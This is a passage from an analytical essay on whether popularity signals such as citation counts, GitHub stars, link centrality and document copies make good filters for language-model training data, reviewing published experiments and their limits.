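A second analysis, in the 2020 version, treated the effect as linear across the whole ranking. From the least to the most cited references, the quality rating rose by about 11 points when respondents did not see the citation count and by about 17 when they did. This suggests that respondents saw some difference in quality on their own, and that seeing the count made the difference look about 50% larger.

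Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude from this analysis that showing citation counts hurts about 90% of papers. The coefficients in the 2020 version imply a figure closer to 85%, because the effect is −5.035 points plus 0.059 for each percentile, which reaches zero at the 85th percentile.

These effects are modest, at 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, but they may be larger in ordinary use. The respondents had already cited the papers, so many had formed a view of them, and some probably knew the citation counts. Someone scanning search results has much less information for judging a paper.

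The same experiment also checked the survey's main result. If people had exaggerated the influence of famous papers to look well read, reminding them how famous a paper was should have raised the influence they reported. Showing them its citation count made no measurable difference.

The evidence for the rest of the path from citation count to influence is only correlational. Respondents had discovered highly cited papers earlier in their projects, more often through colleagues and talks, and knew their contents better. These differences would make influence more likely, but they would also appear if the papers were simply better. The 2020 version attributed the pattern mainly to status, calling it a "double status effect" in which fame brings both more citations and more meaningful ones. By 2022 the team had softened this claim and suspected that underlying differences in quality remain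 key.

This dispute matters a good deal to a developer who wants to measure quality, but hardly at all to one who wants to measure influence, since a paper that shaped later research because it was famous still shaped it. If fame attracts citations, part of a paper's count would reflect its earlier citations rather than its quality, as songs' download counts partly reflected earlier downloads in the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues.

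### How highly cited scientists rate their own papers

Another way to test citation counts is to ask researchers which of their own papers matter most. Ioannidis, Boyack and colleagues (2014), in *Bibliometrics*, put this question to 400 of the world's most cited biomedical scientists. They took the names from a list that Boyack et al. (2013) had built from Scopus, a large citation database, to find people with sustained success in highly influential work.

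Each scientist received a list of their ten most cited papers from 2005 to 2008, and 123 replied, covering 1,214 papers. Nassi-Calò reports that only 20 of the 123 (16%) said the list left out their most important paper from those years. Those 20 missing papers were still among the more highly cited of the period.

That is a fairly easy test to pass. If someone published 15 papers in those four years, a randomly chosen one would be in their top ten two times out of three. The chance falls to one in ten for someone who published 100, which would make 84% impressive. Biomedical scientists at this level tend to publish a lot, so the result probably reflects real agreement between citation counts and the scientists' own judgement. But a scientist's most important paper could be only their tenth most cited and still pass the test. The scientists also knew which of their papers had done well, and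 that may have influenced which ones they considered important.

The scientists also scored each paper from 0 to 100 on six qualities. Scores for continuous progress, broad interest and synthesis of earlier work averaged around 50. Scores for disruptive innovation, surprise and difficulty in getting published were mostly between 20 and 40. Ioannidis and colleagues treat the first three qualities as signs of evolution and the other three as signs of revolution, though with some hesitation about publication difficulty. By their own scoring, these scientists' most cited papers mostly extended existing work rather than overturning it.

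Evolutionary work isn't necessarily routine, since the most celebrated discoveries are usually evolutionary too. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier classification of 335 papers that *Science* had cited in its annual "Breakthrough of the Year". In 77% of them, the researchers had worked on a known question and reached an answer in line with existing theory. Only 11% challenged the earlier literature. A low disruption score therefore puts a paper in the same group as most breakthroughs.

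Some researchers have tried to detect disruption from the citations themselves. The disruption index looks at later papers and sorts them by whether they cite a given work, its references, or both:

disruption = (cite only the work − cite both) / (cite only the work + cite both + cite only its references)

If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. This suggests that the work has partly replaced what came before it. Leibel and colleagues compared such scores with researchers' assessments of their own papers and found that the two did not correspond. They acknowledge that either the index or the self-assessments could be at fault, but the index is not yet a dependable way to identify groundbreaking papers.

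### Rivals have lower counts than background

Some evidence suggests that high citation counts go with routine mentions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, examined 132,913 citations in 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025. A language model labelled each citation as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. "Contrasting" covered competing approaches, contradictory findings, and baselines that the citing paper tries to beat. The labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 73% of a 90-sentence sample.

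| Citation in a human-written paper | Share of citations | Average citations of the cited paper | Average age of the cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 583 | 2.9 years |
| Contrasting | 19% | 322 | 2.3 years |
| Mentioning | 60% | 670 | 3.1 years |

Papers that researchers cite to dispute or compete with have fewer than half as many citations as papers they cite for background. A citation cutoff between those two levels would tend to keep the background papers and remove the competing ones, even though a competing result is often the reason for the new paper.

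Liu and colleagues and the Teplitskiy survey measured different things, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues classified the role of a citation from its wording, while Teplitskiy and colleagues asked about its effect on the citing author. A background mention can refer to a paper that shaped the whole project, and authors can add a contrast after the work is finished because a reviewer asked for it. Age also explains part of the gap, since rival papers are almost a year younger and a paper's citation count can still be growing quickly at two or three years old. The survey's main result held when Teplitskiy and colleagues took publication year into account. Papers cited for support have nearly as many citations as those cited for background, so contrast is the category that stands out.

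Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when language models choose the citations. They removed each citing sentence and gave a model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works originally cited. The model had to write a replacement sentence and name that many real papers. They tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, none of which is among the strongest available now.

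All six models wrote fewer contrasting citations than people did (11% to 17%, against 19%), and five wrote more supporting ones (up to 41%). Where the human author had written a contrast, the model also wrote one only 35% to 51% of the time, and it often wrote an endorsement instead. For example, one author had cited a paper for the claim that language models lack a working ability to reason about other people's beliefs. In the same place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and suggested that they have this ability.

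The models also chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones human authors chose for the same type of citation. This gap was largest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models chose less cited papers than human authors did. The gap in age was largest for contrasting citations, where the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones human authors chose.

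Models cannot name papers published after their training data ends, which probably pushes their choices towards older work. The age pattern persisted, however, when Liu and colleagues looked only at papers within every model's knowledge. The models also invented many references. The team could match between 40% and 82% of the models' references to real publications, compared with 87% of the human ones, and left out the rest. Models are likely to remember famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, so leaving out the unmatched references may make their choices look more conventional than they are. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its shift towards positive wording essentially unchanged.

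If researchers increasingly let models suggest references, citation counts will depend partly on which papers appeared most often in earlier models' training data. Training new models on those counts would then teach them to favor the same papers. Nobody has yet measured how many published citations come from models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Is a widely used method routine?

People who call highly cited papers routine can mean that the citations are perfunctory, that the papers describe tools, or that the papers didn't overturn anything. The survey is strong evidence that the citations aren't generally perfunctory. *Nature*'s lists support the claim that the papers describe tools. Ioannidis and colleagues support the claim that the papers didn't overturn anything, but a survey of most breakthroughs would find the same.

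That leaves tools, where the evidence is less clear than the survey's percentages suggest. A biochemist who measured protein with Lowry's method could report major influence, since the survey gives the choice of method as an example of it. But the same biochemist could truthfully report very minor influence, which the survey describes as meaning the paper would have been very similar without the cited work, because another protein assay would have given much the same results.

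This ambiguity could partly explain why influence rises with citations. If the most cited papers are disproportionately methods papers, and people tend to tick "major" for methods, the share of major influence will rise with citation count even when the methods were interchangeable. The published curve combines all types of influence, but respondents also marked whether each reference had influenced their topic, theory, data or methods, so it should be possible to separate them.

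I would draw the line at replaceability, meaning how different later research would have been if the method had never appeared.

By that standard, the influence of Lowry's assay was shallow. Thousands of researchers relied on it, but most of their findings would probably have been the same with another assay. The transformer is harder to replace because later language models build on the design itself. Both papers describe methods and have enormous citation counts, but the counts don't show this difference in influence.

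How much that matters depends on what the developer wants. A model that helps in a laboratory should know the standard protein assay very well, and a high citation count is a good reason to include the assay's paper in the training text. But if a reward for judging research ideas takes its labels from citation counts, the model will learn to favour reusable tools, reviews and reporting standards over discoveries that everyone soon takes for granted. Many useful ideas are tools, so this would not be a disaster, but the model's standard would be narrower than "good research" suggests.

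Classifying citations by function could help separate background mentions from real dependence. It would not correct the undercount for the double helix paper, because papers that used the discovery without citing it left no citations to classify.

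## GitHub stars as a filter for code

Unlike a citation, which comes with text that shows what it was for, a GitHub star is just a click. It raises the project's count by one whether the person who clicked runs the software every day or has never opened it.

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed the person who had most recently starred each of several thousand very popular projects and asked why. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and 36.7% used it or had used it (respondents could give more than one reason). Stars therefore measure attention more than use. This fits the earlier research that He and colleagues review, in which star counts did not correlate highly with downloads or installations.

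Curators had reasons to use stars anyway. In the same survey by Borges and Valente, 73% of developers said they look at the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. A curator can also read the count before downloading any code. The Pile, a large mixed dataset behind several early open models, took its code from repositories with more than 100 stars.

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, trained the PolyCoder models only on code from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. They copied the most popular repositories in each of 12 programming languages, up to about 25,000 per language so that a few languages would not dominate. Removing duplicates and very long or very short files left 254 GB of code from 147,095 repositories. All three sizes of PolyCoder trained on this data, so we can't tell from their scores whether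 the star threshold helped.

### Testing the threshold

BigCode, the open collaboration behind SantaCoder, tested filtering code by GitHub stars. Ben Allal and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a set of Java, JavaScript and Python files, leaving 268 GB. They then trained one model on all of it and an otherwise identical model on only the files from repositories with at least five stars. They chose five because they thought a lower number would not indicate popularity.

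Even this low threshold removed 69% of the data by volume. More than 40% of the files came from projects with no stars, and raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 118 billion tokens, which took 3.1 days on 96 GPUs.

The team used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, translated into all three languages. The model read a description of a function and wrote the code, which hidden tests then checked. In a third test, the model had to reproduce one missing line exactly. Each cell below gives the result after training on all the code, then on starred code only.

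| | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 110 → 36 GB | 83 → 21 GB | 76 → 27 GB |
| HumanEval, solved at first attempt | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| HumanEval, solved within 100 attempts | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| MBPP, solved at first attempt | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| MBPP, solved within 100 attempts | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
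| Missing line reproduced | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.37 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a five-point drop is about eight problems, and any single comparison could be luck. But the model trained on starred code scored lower in all 15 comparisons.

The model trained on starred code did score higher at writing docstrings, the short descriptions programmers put at the top of a function. It scored 18.04 against 17.67 on a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the test being in Python, which made up 32% of the starred data and 28% of the full data. If they are right, the Python column in the table looks worse for the filter, because the model trained on a larger share of Python and still wrote worse Python code.

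*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star threshold. The model trained on all the code again did better, but the model trained on starred code had the lower training loss, meaning it predicted its own training text more accurately.

### Lower loss and worse code

Each model's training loss is measured on its own training data, so the two losses aren't directly comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average loss per token is 0.5 in conventional files and 1.1 in unusual ones. If the data is half of each, the average loss is 0.8. A filter that leaves 90% conventional files lowers the average to 0.56, even if the model predicts neither kind any better. The model also trains on fewer unusual files, and a benchmark may test that kind of code.

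Repetition can have the same effect. A model that trains on a smaller dataset several times will predict it better on later passes without necessarily learning more about code in general.

In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared one code model's training loss with its scores on seven programming tasks at 20 checkpoints. Training loss tracked the scores well, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.91, and loss on the tasks' reference solutions tracked them better, at 0.74 to 0.96. But this was one model trained on one dataset, where falling loss mostly reflects more training. The connection breaks when models are trained on different datasets, and a fair comparison would then need both models' loss on the same unseen files.

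Huang and colleagues assume that starred code is higher quality but less diverse. They support the claim about diversity with a plot of the data with and without the filter, which shows that filtering shifts the distribution of files. They also report finding plenty of well-structured, algorithmically rich code in "the filtered data". That phrase could mean either the code the filter kept or the code it removed, but their conclusion that stars are a poor criterion follows only if they mean the latter.

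### Why the filter hurt

The simplest explanation is that the filter left too little data. Both SantaCoder models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one limited to starred code trained on each file about 3.2 times as often. At roughly three characters per token, it made about four passes through its data, while the other made slightly more than one. A model learns less from later passes, for the same reason that extra copies of a common document add almost nothing.

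Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training, so dataset size can't fully explain the gap. This is a good argument if the gap opened during the first quarter or so of training, before the model with less data had trained on any file twice.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues is further evidence that the loss of data alone does not explain why the star filter hurt. They removed duplicates from GitHub's Python code by comparing whole repositories, which left 99 billion tokens, and by comparing individual files, which left 33 billion. A model trained on the smaller set, which had less repetition, did much better. The star filter cut SantaCoder's data by a similar proportion, to just under a third, but made the results worse.

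SantaCoder's data, by contrast, had already been deduplicated. Almost every file the star filter removed was distinct, so the filter reduced both the amount of distinct code and its variety. Training a model on a random 83 GB sample of the original 268 GB would have separated the effects of these two changes, because the sample would have been just as small but kept the original mix of files. Neither team did this.

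Stars may also favour certain kinds of project. Borges and Valente sorted the 5,000 most-starred repositories by hand and found that 59% were libraries or frameworks and another 19% were tools for developers. HumanEval and MBPP test short, self-contained functions, and code like that may be more common in coursework and practice projects that nobody stars. This is a guess, and Borges and Valente's list is weak evidence for it, since even the least-starred project on it had 1,596 stars. Testing it would require sorting the discarded code by kind of project, which neither team did. The experiments are evidence against the simpler explanation that the filter hurt scores by changing the mix of programming languages, because scores fell in all three languages, including Python, whose share went up.

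Bought stars explain very little. BigCode's report covers work up to December 2022, and Huang and colleagues collected GitHub code up to November 2023. A study by He and colleagues found that fake-star campaigns began to grow in 2022 but surged only in 2024, and that fake stars never exceeded about 1% of a month's stars. Bought stars also let bad projects past a threshold, so they don't explain the filter's main effect, which was to exclude projects with few or no stars.

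Fake stars are a bigger concern for a curator who sets a threshold today. In July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign. GitHub deletes most of these projects, and about 90% of all the repositories that He and colleagues flagged were gone by January 2025, so the risk depends on how soon a curator copies them. The detection tool also ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. It would miss someone who got past a five-star filter by asking five friends to star a project.

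Many projects below the threshold are simply unknown. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, studied 622 Python packages released in one week of April 2023, and the median package had no stars. They picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of those, they also bought 50 stars each. The median package with bought stars gained 69 more stars than untreated packages did. Three months later, the team found no effect on downloads or any other activity.

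This differs from the music experiment by Salganik et al., in which visible popularity changed what people chose. Developers may choose software more carefully than teenagers choose songs, or a few dozen stars may be too few to influence them. Shen and Sood acknowledge that buying more stars might have worked. He et al. found that fake stars attracted real attention, but for less than two months.

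Switching from stars to downloads would not prevent manipulation. In their second experiment, Shen and Sood wrote a script that repeatedly downloaded randomly chosen packages, raising the median download count in the official registry from about 20 to about 100.

### What curators use now

Data curators still use stars, but now tend to use them for smaller tasks. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the code files on GitHub are exact copies of other files. From each set of copies, they keep the one in the project with the most stars and the most recent commit. This does no harm because the copies are identical. To judge quality, they apply more than 130 hand-written rules, such as a check on how often a Python file contains "pass", a statement that does nothing.

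ByteDance's Seed group argues in *Seed-Coder* (2025) that such rules conflict with each other and are expensive to extend to new languages. The group trained a model to judge files instead, in these steps:

1. It sampled 222,066 files in common languages.
2. It asked a large language model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, to score each file from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Files that were mostly data, configuration or automatically generated code were to get 0.
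3. It fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict those scores. On 1,178 test files the predictions were off by 0.91 points on average.
4. It ran the small model over all its GitHub code and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10%, which left about a trillion tokens.

The scorer uses only the file's contents, so good code in an unknown project can pass the filter. It also removes a far smaller share of the data than the five-star threshold did, so its mistakes do less damage.

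But a learned scorer has its own biases. When ByteDance used a language model to score web pages about code, shopping sites and documentation scored high because of their tidy formatting, while forums with valuable discussions scored lower. ByteDance had to correct for this.

Xing and colleagues measured how much each of 20,000 files helped a model by training it on that file for one step and checking whether its loss on programming tasks fell. The measure has some validity, since training on the top half of the files generally gave better results than training on the bottom half. They had GPT-4o rate each file's educational value from 1 to 5, but the ratings did not pick out the most useful files, and average helpfulness fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4. Files that the model found easy to predict were not reliably more useful either.

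This result is limited evidence against ByteDance's scorer. Xing and colleagues tested whether ratings can find the best files, which is harder than removing the worst tenth. They also used a different prompt and rating scale. But a model's rating of code can still be a poor guide to what another model will learn from it.

ByteDance kept a star threshold for one part of its data, the commits (recorded changes) that programmers make to existing projects. It took 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies that other users make to work on), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. Stars make more sense here because the aim was to show how working software evolves, and the other three conditions already require a project with some history.

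A 2026 recipe, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, selects whole repositories by the links between their files, whereas curators of web text often use links between sites. It keeps a repository if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same project. The threshold for Ruby is 10%, because a popular Ruby framework hides most of these links. The rule doesn't depend on how many people have seen a project, but it removes any single-file program, however good, because the program has no other project files to import.

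## Links between websites as a sign of quality

A link is closer to a citation than a GitHub star is, because the writer of one page sends readers to another and the surrounding words often show why. Almost every site has links, and Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web archive supplies much of the open training text, publishes link scores for millions of sites. The scores measure centrality, or how well connected a site is in the network of links. Two research teams have trained models on text chosen by centrality, and the results are much weaker than search engines' success with links would suggest.

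### How PageRank works

Page, Brin and colleagues (1998), in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, took academic citation counting as their starting point. Search engines already counted the links to each page, but a plain count gives a link from the Yahoo home page no more weight than a link from an obscure one. PageRank gives each link a share of the score of the page it comes from:

score of a page = sum, over all pages that link to it, of (that page's score / its number of links)

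The definition is circular, so a computer starts with arbitrary scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. The paper's example works equally well for three sites. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Suppose each starts with a third of the total:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
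| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Settled | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A's score is twice B's. C links only to A, so it passes its whole score to A, while B gets only half of A's score.

Each site's settled score is also the share of time that a person clicking random links would spend there. Two sites that linked only to each other would trap this person, so in the full version the person sometimes jumps to a random site. If 15% of moves are jumps, the scores in the example become 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40.

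### Why links might track quality, and why they might not

Making a link takes a little effort, and people seldom link to pages they consider worthless. Kleinberg argued in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* that whoever creates a link confers some authority on the page it points to. PageRank also did well in early tests. A search for "University" that looked only at page titles and sorted the matches by PageRank returned a list of leading universities. On Stanford's web pages, PageRank computed from a partial crawl predicted the total number of links to a page better than the number of links the crawl had found so far.

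The highest-scoring pages in July 1996 resemble the top of a citation ranking. The download page for the Netscape browser was first, the home page of a visitor counter was fifth, and a program for server statistics was tenth. Like Lowry's protein assay, these were tools, and people linked to them because they used them. Page and colleagues also found that copyright warnings, disclaimers and mailing-list archives ranked too high because many related pages link to them.

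Kleinberg noted that some links confer no authority, such as "Click here to return to the main menu" and paid advertisements. He deleted all links between pages of the same site. For credits such as "This site designed by", which may appear on every page of a site, he suggested counting only the first four to eight links from one site to the same page. Neither rule excludes pages that are popular regardless of topic. When he gathered pages about the Java programming language, those with the most incoming links included advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop.

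### Five groups sorted by PageRank

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a testbed in which researchers change the training text and keep everything else fixed. The team took PageRank scores for web hosts (single web addresses such as en.wikipedia.org) from Common Crawl. They sorted already cleaned web text into five groups by its host's score and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each group. The test scores below are averages over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

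| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all five groups | 27.8 |
| Group 1 | 26.1 |
| Group 2 | 27.3 |
| Group 3 | 26.6 |
| Group 4 | 26.3 |
| Group 5 | 27.1 |

Group 1 is probably the best-linked fifth, since the paper elsewhere gives 26.1 for the top 20% by PageRank. If PageRank tracked the value of text for training, the scores would fall steadily from group 1 to group 5, or rise steadily if the numbering runs the other way, but they do neither.

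All five groups scored below the random sample, which could mean that a mixture of sites is worth more than any one group. This is weak evidence, though, because the random sample would come first one time in six by luck even if all six datasets were equally good. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not properly explore the variation between runs.

Loss of data might explain why star filters fail, but it does not explain the failure here. In the same paper, a small text classifier raised the score from 27.5 for unfiltered text to 30.2. In runs with a larger model, keeping only the top 10% of text by that classifier worked better than keeping 20%. The classifier learned to tell good examples from random web pages, and some of the good examples were Reddit answers that readers had voted to a score of at least five. A usage count therefore helped choose examples of good writing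 for the best filter, but the classifier scored each page by its words.

### Hubs or fringes

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) asked whether PageRank was the wrong measure of centrality. In *Hubs or Fringes*, they tried two other scores on a graph of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links between them.

Betweenness measures how often a site lies on the shortest route between two others. It is the sum, over every pair of other sites, of the fraction of shortest routes between them that pass through the site. In the three-site example, the shortest route from B to A runs through C, and the shortest route from C to B runs through A. No shortest route between A and C passes through B, so B's betweenness is zero.

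Katz centrality gives every site a fixed starting amount and adds a fraction of the score of each site that links to it. Unlike PageRank, it does not divide a site's score among its outgoing links. With a starting amount of 1 and a fraction of one half, A scores 2.8, B scores 2.4 and C, which has two incoming links, scores 3.6.

Each document received the score of its host. Calculating the scores took under three hours on one GPU for Katz and under six hours on four GPUs for betweenness. Training one 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 90 hours on four GPUs. Badoni and colleagues trained models of that size on 28 billion tokens and 0.4-billion-parameter models on 8 billion, and tested them on 23 tasks. The test results reported here are plain accuracies for the larger models, so they are not comparable with the rescaled scores above.

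| Tasks | Random sample | Central, Katz | Peripheral, Katz | Central, betweenness | Peripheral, betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.3 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Comprehension | 37.9 | 35.5 | 38.6 | 37.1 | 36.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 34.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 33.9 | 35.4 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 19.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Language | 39.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
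| All 23 tasks | 39.8 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 40.0 |

Badoni and colleagues conclude that central sites help more with symbolic reasoning, such as completing a sequence of brackets, while peripheral sites help more with facts and common sense. They suggest that central sites expose a model to widely reusable patterns and peripheral ones to specialised knowledge.

The evidence for the reasoning gain is thin. Under Katz centrality, peripheral sites raised reasoning scores by 1.2 points, almost as much as the 1.4 points from central sites. The baseline also looks wrong, since the paper's scores for the four reasoning tasks average 19.6 for the random sample, not 19.0. With 19.6 as the baseline, the gain from central sites falls to 0.8 points. One of the four tasks has only 32 questions, so one more correct answer there also raises the category average by 0.8 points.

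The evidence linking peripheral sites to factual knowledge is better. Under Katz centrality, the gain came from trivia, science questions and completing factual statements, but under betweenness centrality, almost half of it came from logic puzzles in the US law school entrance exam, which the benchmark groups with the knowledge tasks.

### What links add to a classifier

The best selection by links alone took half its text from the most central sites and half from the most peripheral. The other rows below show how that compares with judging the pages by their content.

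| How the team chose the text | Average over 23 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 |
| Top sites by a close substitute for PageRank | 39.6 |
| Equal mix of central and peripheral sites | 41.4 |
| Mix of topics and formats | 42.1 |
| Quality classifier alone | 42.3 |
| Topics and formats, with the classifier | 43.4 |
| Equal mix of sites, with the classifier | 43.8 |

PageRank failed again. The equal mix gained 1.6 points over random sampling, the classifier gained 2.5, and the two together gained 4.0, so links appear to add 1.5 points to the classifier's gain.

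Most of that 1.5-point gain comes from two of the 23 tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the classifier-only model scored 50.8, about chance, and the combined model scored 62.4. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the classifier-only model scored 21.9 and the combined model 32.5. Without these two tasks, the gain from links falls to about 0.6 points. Scores on both tasks also vary widely between similar models. In one series of runs, the BoolQ score was 46.4 when three-quarters of the text came from central sites and 62.5 when all of it did.

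Badoni and colleagues tried 18 ways of combining centrality with the classifier, and all 18 beat the classifier alone. However, all 18 were compared with the same classifier-only run, so if that run scored unusually low by chance, they would all look good. It also hardly mattered whether central or peripheral sites were preferred. Favouring central sites gave 42.8 in one series, and favouring peripheral ones gave 43.6.

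The formula for combining the scores may explain this. As printed, it subtracts the highest score from each score and takes the exponential of the result. Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, so its value becomes 1, while a site with a betweenness near zero gets 0.82. Nearly all sites are near zero and get practically the same value, so their order depends almost entirely on the classifier. The "central" and "peripheral" selections would then contain mostly the same documents, apart from those on a few giant sites. If the team took logarithms of the scores first, which the paper does not mention, centrality would affect the selection much more.

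### Why Facebook and Google rank highest

The ten sites with the highest betweenness include Facebook, Google, YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn. A site scores high only if short routes lead both into it and out of it. Millions of businesses put a Facebook button on their pages, and public Facebook pages link out to shops, clubs and news stories, so the shortest route from a florist's website to a football club's may well run through Facebook. If the scores are shares of all shortest routes, as their size suggests, about a fifth of those routes pass through Facebook.

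A florist that links to Facebook isn't recommending the text there. A post sampled from facebook.com advertises a company's new merchandise, and a page sampled from google.com shows Kellogg's share price. English Wikipedia ranks tenth, behind three little-known sites, toptohigh.com, articlement.com and kingranks.com. Their sampled text covers marketing advice, a shuttle service in Colorado and the history of the swastika, which suggests that they are article directories, which often exist to carry links.

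The eighth-ranked site is gmpg.org, which hosts a small standard for marking personal relationships in web links. Its sampled page is a four-step guide to adopting the standard. Such a specialised page is unlikely to have reached the top ten because readers recommended it.

Some links in the data aren't visible to readers. Common Crawl's web graphs include links to images, web fonts and JavaScript libraries (ready-made code that pages load), according to its *cc webgraph statistics*. A site counts as linking to another even if it only loads fonts from it.

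A graph of hosts already includes both of Kleinberg's corrections, because it drops links within a host and counts a thousand links from one host to another as one. But a Facebook button on each of a million sites still counts a million times, and removing those links requires knowing what they are for. Page and colleagues made their random surfer always jump back to one chosen home page, and mailing-list archives no longer ranked too high. A curator could have the surfer restart only from trusted sites, but neither Kleinberg nor Page and colleagues tested this for training text.

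Links had also affected the random samples before either team began. Common Crawl (2017) uses its ranking of hosts to decide where to crawl next. At that time it knew of 385 million hosts but had visited only 65 million of them in the three months of crawling used to build the graph. The "peripheral" sites in these experiments are therefore peripheral only among sites Common Crawl had visited, and the experiments can't show the value of text on sites it never reached.

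### From small models to large ones

Li and colleagues tested whether results from small models predict results from larger ones. They compared ten ways of selecting text at several model sizes. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 0.4 billion, 0.96 with those at 1.4 billion and 0.98 with those at 2.8 billion. PageRank's failure at 1.4 billion would therefore probably carry over to larger models. But a high correlation across methods with very different scores doesn't guarantee that methods a point or two apart will keep the same order.

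The selections based on links ranked differently at the two model sizes. Badoni and colleagues tested six mixes of central and peripheral text at both sizes. The equal betweenness mix was the best at 1.4 billion parameters and the worst at 0.4 billion, where it scored 31.5 against 32.5 for a random sample. The best mix for the small model, with a quarter of its text from sites that Katz ranks as central, was the worst for the larger one. The paper reports that the gain from the best mix grew from 0.1 points to 1.6 and suggests that it may keep growing, but this compares a different mix at each size, each chosen for its test score. Still, five of the six mixes beat the random sample at the larger size, which would be surprising if links carried no information.

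Experiments on small models also can't reveal everything a model might learn from peripheral sites. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, has four options per question, and all the models in the main comparison scored between 23.7 and 25.4, about what random guessing would give. A model from Li and colleagues with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens of classifier-selected text, scored 50.8. A larger model can also remember more rare facts, so specialised sites may be more useful to it than these experiments suggest.

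However, larger models need more text, which limits how selective a curator can be. Badoni and colleagues chose 28 billion tokens from a pool of about 200 billion, while Li and colleagues trained their final model on about 2.6 trillion. The more of the available text a developer has to use, the less a ranking of sites can exclude. Centrality would then matter mainly for deciding which sites to upsample, which neither team tried.

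## Copies of a document as a sign of quality

Websites copy text from each other, so a web crawl often contains the same article many times. For years curators kept one copy of each document and discarded the rest. Some now count the copies and repeat heavily copied documents in the training data, on the theory that people copy and preserve what is good. This has worked better than filtering by stars or PageRank, although the number of copies also depends on factors that have little to do with anyone's judgement of quality.

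### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short fingerprint and look for fingerprints that occur twice. But many copies differ in a date, a menu or a few words, and a single changed letter produces a different fingerprint. Curators find these near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997. Take two invented notices:

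> The library opens at nine on weekdays

> The library opens at ten on weekdays

MinHash works in four steps:

1. Cut each text into overlapping runs of words. With runs of two, each notice has six ("the library", "library opens" and so on). The notices share four runs and have eight different ones between them, so their overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is 4/8 = 0.5.
2. Give each run a number using a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input but always gives the same run the same number.
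3. Keep only the lowest number in each text.
4. Repeat with other hash functions. The list of lowest numbers is the text's signature.

| Run of words | Found in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the library | both | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| library opens | both | 7 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| opens at | both | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| on weekdays | both | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| at nine | first | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
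| nine on | first | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| at ten | second | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| ten on | second | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Lowest in first notice | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest in second notice | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The signatures agree in two of four positions, which matches the overlap of 0.5. The lowest of the eight numbers is equally likely to fall on any run. If it falls on a shared run, both notices have the same lowest number, and otherwise they don't. The chance of agreement therefore equals the overlap, though four numbers give only a rough estimate.

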